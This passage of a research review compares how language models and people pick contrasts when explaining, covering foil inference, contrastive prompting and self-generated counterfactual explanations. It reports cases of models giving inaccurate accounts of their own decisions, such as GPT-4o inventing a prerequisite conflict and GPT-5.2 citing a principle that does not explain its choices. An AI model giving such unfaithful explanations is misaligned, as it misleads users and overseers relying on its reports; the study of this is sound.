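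They used R², as they had for people, to test whether a model's foil choices followed its own answers to the other questions. They also tested whether the model chose the same foils as people. For this they counted the vignettes in which the model's most common choice was also the most common human choice, and calculated the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model's percentages would forecast the human choices.

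| | R², prior expectation | R², closeness | R², hindsight expectation | Matches with the most common human foil (of 15) | Cross-entropy with human foils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.67 | | 0.86 (between halves of the sample) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 10 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 12 | 1.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 6 | 2.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 5 | 2.63 |

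Hindsight expectation was clearly the best predictor for GPT-5.2 and Llama, as it was for people, but it explained only about half as much of the variation in the models' choices as in people's. For Mistral, closeness predicted choices slightly better than hindsight expectation did, but in the wrong direction, because the model tended to choose foils it had judged less similar to what happened. None of the measures predicted Qwen's choices.

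Random guessing would match the most common human foil in about five of the 15 vignettes. Qwen did no better than that, and Mistral did hardly better. GPT-5.2 had 10 matches and Llama had 12. Random guessing would produce 10 or more matches less than 1% of the time, so these two models were almost certainly not guessing at random. However, the vignettes are variations on only five scenarios, so they are not fully independent. The difference of two matches is too small to show that Llama is better at this than GPT-5.2.

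The cross-entropies look much worse. Giving each alternative a one-in-three chance in every vignette would score 1.10, and even the best models did worse than that. Yet Llama chose the same foil as most people in 12 of the 15 vignettes. The way models vary their answers can explain why both results are correct.

### Fifty samples and fifty people

Suppose that 70% of people choose one foil, 20% another and 10% a third, while a model chooses the most popular foil in all 50 samples. The model agrees with the majority, but its cross-entropy is 1.40, which is worse than the even forecast's. Besch and Gerstenberg's formula gives a foil that never came up in 50 samples about a 1% chance, so the 30% of people who chose the other two foils greatly increase the model's cross-entropy.

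If the model did this in 12 vignettes and always chose the 20% foil in the other three, its average would be 1.87. Llama, with its 12 matches, scored 1.65. One would therefore expect a score like Llama's from a model that usually agrees with most people but varies its answers less than they do. The 70–20–10 split is also fairly realistic, because two large groups of people who both split that way would have a cross-entropy of 0.80, close to the 0.86 that Besch and Gerstenberg found between halves of their sample.

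Other experiments suggest that models do vary less than people. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers and ran them on 50 models. From one run to the next, GPT-5.2's answers had 72% of the variability found among people, Gemini 3.1 Pro's had 38% and Claude Opus's had 10%. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), the most common completion of an analogy made up 64% of human responses and 85% of model responses.

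The temperature setting in the foil experiment probably made the answers even less varied. Temperature controls how often a model chooses a less probable word. Wu and colleagues measured variability at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Besch and Gerstenberg used 0.7, which favours the more probable answers. At this setting, a model that gave three foils probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% would choose them about 81%, 14% and 5% of the time. Even a model whose probabilities matched the human ones exactly would therefore have looked less varied than people.

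Raising the temperature may not solve the problem. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) asked 108 people and Llama-3.3-70B to rate someone's ability after reading sentences such as "Mike can bake a cake" with "even" or "only" added. Both rated ability higher after the sentences with "only", but people's ratings for those sentences averaged 4.31 out of 5, while the model gave a 5 every time. In a follow-up on some of the sentences, the model's answers barely changed at temperatures between 0 and 2. Temperature has little effect when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer.

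Brousse and Radpour conclude that sampling one model many times is not the same as sampling many people. People differ because they interpret a sentence differently, whereas repeated samples from a model vary slightly around one judgement. If so, it would be fairer to compare a model with an individual participant. In the 70–20–10 example, a typical participant would choose the most popular foil in 10 or 11 of 15 vignettes, so GPT-5.2's 10 and Llama's 12 would be ordinary results for one person. Besch and Gerstenberg have published their data, so anyone could check how often individual participants agreed with the majority.

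Another option is to ask a model what percentage of people would choose each answer. When Wu and colleagues did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the typical gap between its answers and the human ones on text experiments fell from 0.29 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The same method would work for foils. It would test the model's predictions about people, but a model that predicts human foils well could still answer the wrong question in conversation.

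### Whether the choices are grounded in expectations

Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that the models' foil choices are not reliably connected to their expectations, and that the models struggle to infer an unstated foil. They base this partly on the lower R² values and partly on the second analysis, which used the models' answers about expectation or closeness to forecast their foil choices. For all four models, all these forecasts did worse than the even forecast.

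This second result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model can fail the test even if its foil choices and expectations usually agree. Suppose a model never varies its answer to a given question, and its foil matches its hindsight answer in 11 of 15 vignettes, compared with about five for random guessing. Its R² would be 0.36, nearly the same as GPT-5.2's.

A forecast that gives a 98% chance to the model's hindsight answer and 1% to each of the other alternatives would score about 108 points lower in total than the even forecast. It would gain about 54 points on each of the 11 matches but lose about 175 on each of the four mismatches. (The points are units of log-probability, the scale the researchers used.) The mismatches lower the total so much because each of the 50 identical samples counts as a separate failure, although they all repeat a single judgement.

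The real scores were lower, at –443 for GPT-5.2 and –281 for Llama, so this example does not fully explain them. But the human results also show that a predictor can do worse than the even forecast and still be related to foil choices, as was the case for prior expectation.

The R² values are more informative, and the difference between 0.67 and 0.37 may well be real. But the human figure comes from comparing the averages of different groups of about 50 people. Averaging removes much of the individual inconsistency, while 50 samples from one model keep that model's peculiarities. No participant answered both the hindsight question and the foil question, so the study does not show how closely one person's foil follows from that person's expectations. That link might be looser than 0.67 suggests.

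The negative conclusion holds for the small models. Qwen's foil choices had no detectable connection with any of its other answers, and neither Qwen nor Mistral agreed with people much more often than chance. The choices of GPT-5.2 and Llama were moderately connected with hindsight expectation and agreed fairly well with the most common human choice. The abstract's word "inconsistent" reasonably describes the four models together but is too harsh for these two.

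Besch and Gerstenberg also write that the models' choices follow "high-probability token sequences" that overlap with human hindsight without being "functionally grounded" in it. This is an interpretation, because the researchers recorded which letters the models chose and did not examine the calculations that produced them. It also wouldn't distinguish a model that works out what the asker must have expected from one that doesn't, since every language model generates text by choosing probable tokens. The word "sequences" barely applies here anyway, because each answer in this experiment was a single letter.

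A better test would change what the asker expects and leave the rest of the story alone. If the story said that the asker had just told Sally to use the air conditioning, a listener who considers the asker's expectations should choose air conditioning as the foil. Besch and Gerstenberg propose something similar for people, varying what the asker and the explainer each believe. Each scenario in the existing data has three versions, so one could also check whether a model that changes its hindsight answer between versions of Sally's story also changes its foil. This would still be evidence about behaviour, but it would be harder to explain by a general preference for certain phrases.

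### Models that reason before answering

The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't write anything first, whereas participants could think before answering. Besch and Gerstenberg must also have tested GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off, because they set the temperature to 0.7 and, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, developers can set the temperature only when reasoning is off. OpenAI advises developers who use the model this way to encourage it to outline its steps before answering, which it couldn't do in one letter.

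Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that future work use chain-of-thought to find out whether models that choose human-like foils consider what else could have happened. No follow-up on foils with reasoning models appears to have come out by early December 2026. The closest evidence covers only expectations. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people and eight reasoning models to rate 210 pairs of sentences, such as "There was an accident on the highway" and "Traffic was worse than usual", for how likely the second was given the first, from 0 to 100. Each pair had ratings from at least 25 people and 30 runs of each model.

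The models largely agreed with people about very likely and very unlikely outcomes but much less about outcomes in between, and they rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale. Their ratings almost never varied as much as people's, and Gemini-3's varied less on every pair. Letting models reason would therefore probably not fix the cross-entropy in the foil experiment. It might improve their choice of foil, but a foil is hardest to guess when several alternatives are plausible, which is when reasoning models' expectations differ most from people's.

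Larger models may be better at guessing the foil. Wu and colleagues found that larger models' average answers were closer to human averages across their text experiments. Llama-3.1-70B had an R² of 0.48 with human answers and Mistral-7B had 0.30, which is consistent with the gap between them in the foil experiment. The best model reached 0.59, far below the 0.93 that Wu and colleagues estimate for agreement between groups of people. These experiments cover many kinds of everyday judgement, so they are only indirect evidence about foils.

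### Asking instead of guessing

A model might do better or worse in a real conversation than in the experiment. A typed question lacks the spoken stress on "Sally" that would point to Frank as the foil, but earlier messages may reveal what the asker expected. The explainer also has to think of possible foils in conversation, while the experiment supplied three. Besch and Gerstenberg note that people may favour foils for which they have a good explanation. All the vignettes were about someone's action, so the results may not apply to a question such as why the sun is yellow.

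A model in conversation also doesn't have to settle on one foil. For ambiguous requests, OpenAI suggests instructing GPT-5.2 to ask up to three clarifying questions or set out two or three plausible interpretations. A model could explain both why Sally acted rather than Frank and why she chose the window, though the answer would be longer and less selective.

Considering more than one foil may also help the explainer. In an experiment with 340 adults, *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation* found that committing to one contrast made people less likely to discover other patterns that predicted the outcome. Someone explaining why Alex rather than somebody else ate the cake looks for differences between people and may overlook differences between foods. A model that guesses the wrong foil could similarly mislead a user by directing attention to causes irrelevant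 to what the user wanted to know. Besch and Gerstenberg advise users to state the foil in the question.

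## Explanations written when the contrast is supplied

A model has to guess the foil only when the asker leaves it out, as in Besch and Gerstenberg's work. If the question states the foil, or an instruction tells the model to pick one, the model still has to find a cause that made the difference. Several researchers have built systems that depend on this ability. Their results show how models explain when someone specifies the form of the explanation, and models may explain differently when nobody does.

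### Contrast as a way to get better answers

Early work on contrastive explanations aimed mainly to make models' answers more accurate. *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (Paranjape, Michael and colleagues, 2021) used hand-written templates such as "P are __ while Q are __", and a model filled in the blanks. In one question, someone who has a bag of peanuts and raisins wants a sweeter snack and eats one of the two. A good completion would be that peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet. A second model, GPT2-XL, then chose an answer with the completed sentences added to the question.

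With the best explanations, GPT2-XL's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 60.3% on questions of this type and from 62.6% to 73.4% on questions about practical tasks. When the researchers swapped the two things in each explanation, so that, for example, raisins were salty and peanuts sweet, accuracy fell to 57.6% and 69.5%, still higher than with no explanation. So about half of the improvement on the first type of question, and about two-thirds on the second, didn't depend on getting the contrast the right way round.

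*Large Language Models are Contrastive Reasoners* (Yao, 2024; journal version Yao and Yang, 2026) found a much larger effect from adding "Let's give a correct and a wrong answer" to a question. GPT-4's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 35.9% to 88.8%. But "Let's give a correct answer", which mentions no alternative, raised it to 75.9%, and "Let's think step by step" raised it to 90.9%. Most of the gain probably came from getting the model to write out its working before it gave its answer. On a set of multiple-choice problems, asking for a wrong answer as well lowered accuracy to 62.2%, from 71.7% when the prompt asked only for a correct answer.

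### Turning theories of explanation into prompts

In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) tried to build Miller's account of human explanation into a system that gives feedback to students on online courses. The system starts with a small neural network that predicts from a student's first five weeks of activity whether the student will pass. Three stages follow, which the researchers call causal connection, explanation selection and explanation presentation.

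In the causal connection stage, conventional software works out which behaviours, such as the number of study sessions in week 5, mattered most to the network's prediction. The researchers tried three programs. LIME varies the student's data thousands of times and fits a simple model to the network's responses. The other two look for small changes in behaviour that would reverse the prediction, which is a different task from asking a language model to find such a change for its own decision. The language models take no part in this stage and only receive the candidate causes it produces, which are causes of the network's prediction and not necessarily of the student's success.

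In the selection stage, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B or Gemma 2 9B uses these results, the student's data and the syllabus to write a report, following instructions based on one theory of explanation. In the presentation stage, the model condenses the report into feedback of at most 200 words, following instructions that include Grice's rules of conversation.

Swamy and colleagues count eight theories, though two are versions of contrastive explanation and one is a baseline that only tells the model to think step by step. Using data from 315 students in three courses, they obtained 21,915 explanations. To score these, they wrote four general yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text used the student's data, and one to six more about each theory. Three experts answered the questions for 315 explanations. On a shared batch of 42, GPT-4o matched the experts' answers about 95% of the time, so the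 researchers used it to score all the explanations.

The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for the selection stage. The ranges cover the three programs used to find the important behaviours.

| Prompt | What it told the model to do | All questions | Questions about the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, full | Choose an unusual and relevant foil, then find causes of the fact that are missing from the foil's history | 97.5–98.5% | 97.5–98.4% |
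| Abnormal conditions | Choose a cause that is unusual, recent and under the student's control | 95.1–96.0% | 93.8–95.7% |
| Relevance | Choose causes that matter to the student and that the student doesn't already know | 94.9–96.3% | 92.5–94.9% |
| Necessity and robustness | Choose the most necessary factors and the explanation that would survive changed conditions | 92.9–94.9% | 95.9–99.1% |
| Pearl's model | Choose a minimal set of factors whose change would reverse the prediction | 89.6–94.8% | 88.0–93.9% |
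| Statistical relevance | Name the factors that contribute to the probability of the outcome | 85.9–88.4% | 95.3–99.1% |
| Contrastive, short | Restate the question as "Why P rather than Q?", then find the causes of the difference | 82.2–85.6% | 87.9–89.5% |
| Baseline | Think step by step | 82.0–87.2% | 67.5–81.7% |

GPT-4o followed the selection instructions best, scoring 95% to 97%, ahead of Gemma at 94% and Llama at 85% to 90%. In the presentation stage, Llama and GPT-4o both scored about 99% or more, while Gemma scored 77% to 80%. GPT-4o judged all three models' outputs, including its own, but it rated Llama slightly higher than itself in the presentation stage.

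### The form of a theory and its content

The full contrastive prompt looks much more successful than the short one, but the researchers scored the two with different questions. Texts from the short prompt had to be based "only" on the software's results, while texts from the full prompt had to be based "largely" on them. The short prompt's questions also covered whether the text gave causes that explained the difference between fact and foil. The full prompt's questions left this out and covered how the fact and foil were chosen. The full prompt's score of about 98% therefore shows that models can set up a contrast on request. Citing what made the difference is harder, and the only evidence on whether models do it comes from the short prompt, where GPT-4o and the experts agreed least (82%).

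One of the printed examples fails at this part. The feedback describes the student as on track to pass, so one would expect an explanation of why they will probably pass rather than fail. Instead, the fact is that the student passed no problems in week 5, and the foil is passing problems and working on them more. The main difference is given as a "lack of problem-solving engagement", which comes close to citing the fact as its own cause. The failure is partly due to the instructions, which barred the model from mentioning the prediction in its feedback.

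The examples for abnormal conditions have a similar problem. The network predicted with 99.74% confidence that a student would pass, whose figure for study sessions in week 5 was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o and Gemma called this abnormally low and made it their main explanation, although too little study is a strange reason to expect a pass. Llama described the same figures as high engagement and praised the student for it. The prompt contained the student's own figures but no class average, so the models had no real basis for calling anything abnormal. The scoring questions covered whether a text selected causes because they were abnormal, and a text could pass by claiming that a cause was abnormal.

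Changing the theory also changed the causes less than one might expect. For one student in the user study, the explanations for relevance, abnormal conditions, necessity and Pearl's model all cite the same two causes: too little success with problems in weeks 4 and 5, and poor quiz results in week 5. Only the headings differ, with low engagement with problems listed as an "abnormal cause" in one explanation and an "external factor" in another. Some overlap was inevitable because the language models all worked from the same list of important behaviours, but the overlap still suggests that they had learned each theory's vocabulary better than its method of selecting causes.

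### What students preferred

Swamy and colleagues recruited 114 students, who imagined taking the three courses. Each time, the students saw four explanations, three from iLLuMinaTE and one based directly on the software's results, and chose a favourite. They preferred iLLuMinaTE 89.52% of the time. If this is the share of choices that went to any of its three explanations, students choosing at random would have produced 75%, so the preference is real but smaller than it first appears.

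The ratings also don't show that students preferred contrast. Students rated the contrastive explanations 4.18 out of 5 for usefulness and the software-based ones 3.59, but ratings did not differ significantly between the theories, and the step-by-step baseline was one of the versions they saw. The software-based explanations were fixed templates that listed features under names like "StdTimeBetweenSessions", so students may simply have preferred readable advice.

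The best evidence for contrast comes from a simulation. Students chose an action for the following week, and the researchers changed an imagined student's data to match and reran the prediction. Predicted performance improved most after contrastive explanations, by 28.2%, followed by necessity and robustness explanations, at 24.9%. The simulation used data from only six students, and the gains were only in predicted performance.

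### Explaining a schedule with a constraint solver

In iLLuMinaTE, the model had to work out which behaviours separated a pass from a fail. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, give that step to a constraint solver, a program that finds the best plan allowed by a set of rules. They tested their system on university degree plans and project schedules.

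Suppose a student asks why Programming Fundamentals is not in semester 4 of a six-semester plan. The system adds a rule that puts the course there and requires the new plan to be at least as good as the original. If no plan can satisfy all the rules, the solver extracts a set of conflicting rules in which dropping any one would remove the conflict. The system turns each rule into a sentence, called a reason, and links the reasons that concern the same decisions. GPT-4o then writes an explanation from this "graph of reasons". The model only has to word the explanation, because the foil comes from the student's question and the causes come from the solver.

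This example has eight reasons. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory and runs only in autumn. Students must first take Programming Techniques or Object Oriented Programming, both of which run only in spring and require Programming Fundamentals. A student who took Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, a spring semester, would have to wait until semester 6 to take either course, and the degree would be over before the next autumn. The remaining reason is that nobody can take a course twice.

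To test whether the links helped, the researchers also gave GPT-4o the same reasons as an unconnected list. They compared 65 pairs of explanations for each type of problem and measured completeness, the percentage of the reasons that an explanation mentioned. Completeness was 84% with the graph and 64% without it for degree plans, and 85% and 69% for project schedules. Explanations written from the graph were also about 20 words longer.

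### Selection or omission

Leaving out a third of the reasons could be a good thing, since people usually name only one or two causes. The researchers treat it as a failure, yet they also describe their explanations as selected in Miller's sense, because the solver has already narrowed the rules to a set with nothing superfluous. Selecting by logic in this way can still leave eight or more reasons.

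The printed example points to omission. Without the graph, GPT-4o mentioned that Programming Fundamentals comes before the two spring courses and that nobody can take a course twice. It left out that those courses run only in spring, that one of them must come before Operating Systems Programming, and that Operating Systems Programming is compulsory and runs only in autumn. Instead, it wrote that university rules "may restrict when certain subjects can be taken". The prerequisites it kept do not rule out semester 4, because the student could still take a spring course in semester 6. Semester 4 is too late because of the compulsory autumn course, which the explanation left out. A person who wanted to be brief would more sensibly have kept that course and dropped the rule against repeating courses, which any student would take for granted.

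The averages fit this reading too. With fewer than five reasons, GPT-4o mentioned them all even without the graph, and completeness dropped only for longer lists. A model that selected causes as people do would presumably leave some out of a list of four as well. It seems more likely that GPT-4o lost track of how the reasons fitted together when there were many. The prompt also told it to write "a brief explanation without listing reasons", so it may have left some out to follow that instruction. The researchers identify the missing reasons for only the one example, and they have not yet tested the explanations on users.

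A supplied foil can also mislead a model. In the same degree plan, Programming Fundamentals could have gone in semester 3 with no loss, so there is no reason why it is in semester 2 instead. The solver correctly finds no conflict. Given only the plan and the course data, GPT-4o explained that semester 3 "would violate prerequisite timing", which is false. This is a single example from a model that was among the best in early 2025, but it shows that a model can invent a difference because the question implies one.

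### What a model does without the instruction

The models in iLLuMinaTE followed the instruction to cite statistically relevant factors at least as well as most other instructions, even though people tend to find statistics unsatisfying as explanations. That a model follows a contrastive prompt is therefore poor evidence that it favours contrast. The step-by-step baseline could have provided better evidence, since it didn't tell the model what kind of explanation to give. But iLLuMinaTE scored the baseline texts only on the general questions and on whether they proceeded step by step. Scoring them on the contrastive questions as well would show how often the models contrast without being told to.

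Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested three small open models that read profiles of several candidates, such as films, and chose the one that answered a question. On the same 40 questions, the models explained what was wrong with a rejected candidate 20.8% of the time without being asked and 72.5% of the time when asked. Asking did not improve their choices, which were 68% accurate either way.

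People may contrast more readily than models. In a pilot study by Paranjape and colleagues, ten people answered 100 common-sense questions and explained their reasoning, with no instructions about form. They explicitly contrasted the two possible answers for 76% of one type of question and 64% of another. These rates are far higher than in the ordinary human explanations that Brassard and colleagues collected, so how often people contrast must depend heavily on the question. Rastogi's 20.8% therefore can't be compared directly with the human figures, because the models were given different questions.

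About 32% of the specific complaints in Rastogi's study were false, because the profile did contain the fact that the model called missing. This share was the same whether or not the model had been asked. Rastogi also tested whether the true complaints mattered to the choice. Llama-3.1-8B rejected the film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football did not change its choice.

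Across 387 such cases with four candidates each, the missing fact changed the model's choice more often than an irrelevant sentence did. Cases in which only the missing fact changed the choice were about 3.6 times as common as cases in which only the irrelevant sentence did. The effect was not statistically significant when the same models chose among six candidates, or when Rastogi tested three other models.

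## Asking a model for the smallest change that would reverse its decision

Rastogi checked a model's complaint about a film by adding the missing fact and running the model again. A user can also let the model choose the edit, by asking it what change would reverse its decision. The reply, called a self-generated counterfactual explanation, must accurately describe the model's behavior, whether or not an expert would agree with it.

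*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would need to be different for the model to predict low risk, and the model replies that a blood pressure of 110 would be enough. This reply is contrastive because it gives a difference between the high-risk prediction and its foil, low risk. If no smaller change would have worked, the reply is also selective. It leaves out the man's age and sex, which may have contributed to the prediction but don't need to change.

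With a model, anyone can make the comparison that Lipton thought ideal but impossible to observe. They lower the blood pressure, leave everything else unchanged and ask again in a new conversation.

### Mapping every decision

It is easy to check whether an edit reverses a decision, but much harder to check that no smaller edit would have worked, because nobody can try every rewording of a text. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using small tables of data in which they could try everything. In one task, a house has one of 20 sizes, one to five bedrooms, one to four bathrooms and one to four floors, which makes 1,600 possible houses. They asked each model whether each house would cost more than $1,500,000. A model's decision boundary is the border between the houses it put above that price and the rest.

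They did the same for 1,920 combinations of age and education, where the model predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, and for 1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, where it predicted heart disease. The predictions didn't have to be correct, since the explanations were about the model's decisions.

For every case, the researchers then asked the model to revise the data so that its answer would have been the other one. A revision is valid if the model really does give the other answer to the revised case. To measure minimality, they used Gower's distance. For two cases a and b with p features, this is

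d(a, b) = (1/p) × Σ |aₖ − bₖ| / rangeₖ

so each feature's change counts as a fraction of its range, and the distance is the average of these fractions. The excess distance is how much further the model moved than it needed to, compared with the nearest case that gets the other answer. The researchers calculated it only for valid revisions.

The smallest change by this measure can be several small edits to different features instead of one large edit. It also doesn't have to involve anything unusual about the case, whereas people tend to cite what is abnormal. The test therefore captures only part of what makes human explanations selective.

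### Too much or too little

The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. In one version of the prompt, the researchers asked only for a revision that would change the answer. In the other, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained how they would measure distance. The table averages the results over the seven models.

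| Task | Request | Valid | Excess distance of valid revisions | Found the smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any change | 97% | 0.13 | 9% |
| Income | Smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | Any change | 96% | 0.36 | under 1% |
| House prices | Smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | Any change | 98% | 0.36 | under 1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

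When the models could make any change, they nearly always reversed the decision but changed much more than necessary. When asked to make a house expensive enough, o3 set every feature to its largest possible value 46% of the time. Such a reply is contrastive but hardly selective, because it changes nearly everything. When the models had to find the smallest change, they usually gave one that looked selective but was too small to reverse the decision.

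Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best at the second request on income, with 67% of its answers valid, and o3 did best on house prices, with 40%. Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help, since the two DeepSeek models, which also reason, came last on income, with about 10% valid.

### A boundary with two features

A made-up model shows how both failures happen. Suppose it uses only blood pressure, from 110 to 180 in steps of 10, and cholesterol, from 150 to 300 in steps of 15. Each step above the lowest value adds a point, and the model predicts heart disease at 8 points or more. A patient with a blood pressure of 150 and cholesterol of 240 has 4 + 6 = 10 points. One step of blood pressure is a distance of about 0.07 (a seventh of the range, halved because there are two features), and one step of cholesterol is 0.05.

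| | Blood pressure | Cholesterol | Points | Prediction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patient | 150 | 240 | 10 | Heart disease | 0 |
| Too large a change | 110 | 150 | 0 | No heart disease | 0.59 |
| Too small a change | 150 | 225 | 9 | Heart disease | 0.05 |
| Smallest change that works | 150 | 195 | 7 | No heart disease | 0.15 |

The large change has an excess distance of 0.59 − 0.15 = 0.44. A doctor would learn from it that a very healthy patient would get a different prediction, which the doctor could have guessed. The small change is worse, because a doctor who relied on it would lower the patient's cholesterol to 225 and find the prediction unchanged.

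Someone who knows that higher values mean more risk, but not where this model's boundary is, could always move both features to their lowest or highest values. Every revision would then be valid, with an average excess distance of 0.49. Or they could always move cholesterol by one step. That would reverse the prediction for the 16 of 88 possible patients right next to the boundary, so 18% of the revisions would be valid, with no excess distance.

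These figures are quite close to the real ones for house prices and heart disease, so the small excess distances in the first table are poor evidence that models can find the boundary when they try. Mayne and colleagues point out that a tiny edit succeeds when the case was already near the boundary. Trying these two blind strategies on the models' actual boundaries would show how much of Claude's 67% requires any knowledge of where those boundaries are.

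### Why the models miss the boundary

One possible explanation for the failures is that the decision boundary moves when the wording of the question changes. The researchers had o3 write 50 versions of the income question and gave them to Llama. Of the revisions that had failed originally, 91.4% failed under all 50 versions. Another possible explanation is that the models can't calculate distances. When asked 1,000 times which of four houses was closest to a given one, o3 was always right and the DeepSeek models were nearly always right. The other four models were right 58% to 72% of the time, so poor arithmetic may account for some of their failures but not for o3's.

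Mayne and colleagues also read 30 samples of the larger DeepSeek model's reasoning about houses. The reasoning compared distances competently but never included a prediction of the model's own answer for the revised house. In one sample, it stated that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, as if the question were about the housing market. The researchers then told the model to imagine seeing each revised house afresh, predict its own answer and try at least five candidates. It followed the instructions, but validity rose only from 21% to 23%, and many of its predictions of its own answers were wrong. The researchers suspect that training is responsible, because it rewards models for knowledge about the world and never for predicting their own answers in another conversation.

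### Changing words instead of numbers

*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compares counterfactual explanations with extractive ones, in which the model picks out the words that mattered most. In one film review, the writer mentions signs that the film might be great fun, then adds "Alas, these are only hints." Llama 3 8B called the review negative. It gave that last sentence as its extractive explanation, and for its counterfactual it changed the sentence to "And indeed, these are more than just hints." An extractive explanation is selective, but it has no foil and doesn't show what would have changed the verdict.

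The researchers asked three small models to reverse their verdicts by changing as few words as possible. Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B succeeded 95% and 94% of the time on film reviews, but 41% and 29% of the time on food recall notices, which the models sorted into six kinds of hazard. A film review has only one other possible verdict, but a recall notice has five, and the prompt didn't specify which one to aim for. Llama often chose the right word to change, "salmonella", but replaced it with "E. coli", which is also a biological hazard, so the verdict stayed the same.

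The extractive explanations often matched the words that people had marked as important, though less consistently for films than for recalls. They did not reliably match the words identified as important by measurements of the model's internal calculations. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) extended the work to models of up to 70 billion parameters and a third task. They conclude that an extractive explanation is a prediction, based on the model's training data, of what an explanation would be. Counterfactuals often failed too, but these failures are easy to detect, so they propose generating many candidates at a high temperature and testing each one on the model. Because the tests filter out failures, this produces valid explanations even if the model cannot accurately describe how it makes decisions.

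The 95% on film reviews is compatible with the poor results on tables because the two tasks measure small changes differently. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes a single word but probably takes a review far past the boundary between negative and positive. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models are much better at this kind of editing. On film reviews, the smallest Llama and Qwen models reversed their own verdicts 4% and 12% of the time, and the largest did so 89% and 87% of the time. The edits usually stayed close to the original text, but nobody knows whether smaller ones would have worked.

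Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models list the words behind their verdict before editing the text. The share of edits that fell on words people had marked as evidence rose from 40% to 46%, averaged over all models and both tasks. The models reversed their verdicts less often than when they could see their earlier answer, as the researchers report. Compared with the basic prompt, however, the average reversal rate hardly changed (63% against 62%), so the extra step made the explanations look more human without making them much more accurate.

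### Tests from 2026

Nobody appears to have mapped the full decision boundary of a model newer than o3. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) comes closest. It asked six models, some of them newer than o3, for the smallest realistic change to a medical exam question that would make a different answer correct. In one successful case, doubling a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg doubled the correct dose of heparin. Only 25% of 900 attempts succeeded. Of the failures, 57% left the model's answer unchanged and 26% changed too much, so both of the earlier problems recurred. However, the test was harsh, because the new answer was the first other option on the list and sometimes no small change may have led to it. Other models, mostly GPT-4o mini, judged whether the changes were plausible.

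*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied a more forgiving test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It measured whether a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict how it would answer a similar case in which at most two features differed. Explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations also help people make such predictions. A self-explanation can evidently be informative even if the model cannot find the smallest change that would reverse its decision.

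But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all the predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The principle applied equally to both cases, so it can't explain why the decisions differed.

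Training may give models some of the self-knowledge they lack. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on kinds of prompts not in the training data. A different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour just as well, so this knowledge need not come from introspection. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a small advantage, of 2 to 4 percentage points, for models explaining themselves, so whether introspection contributes remains an open question. Judging a proposed edit is easier than finding the smallest one, but a model that could judge edits reliably could try one after another until it reached its decision boundary.

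### Whether people would do better

People are also often wrong about their own decisions. In an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and almost all of them denied that position had played a part. If people are no better than models at identifying what caused their decisions, the failures described here make model explanations more like human ones.

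The boundary experiments had no human participants, so they can't show whether models resemble people in this respect. One could ask people to judge a few hundred houses and then name the smallest change that would reverse each judgement. The comparison would be imperfect, because people remember their earlier answers and may try to stay consistent with them, while a model in a new conversation has no memory of its earlier answers.

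The doctor in the first example wants to know what the model would predict at a lower blood pressure, and a wrong answer wouldn't help even if people did just as badly. The doctor is better off entering the lower value and running the model again.

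## Which of several causes models pick when a norm is broken

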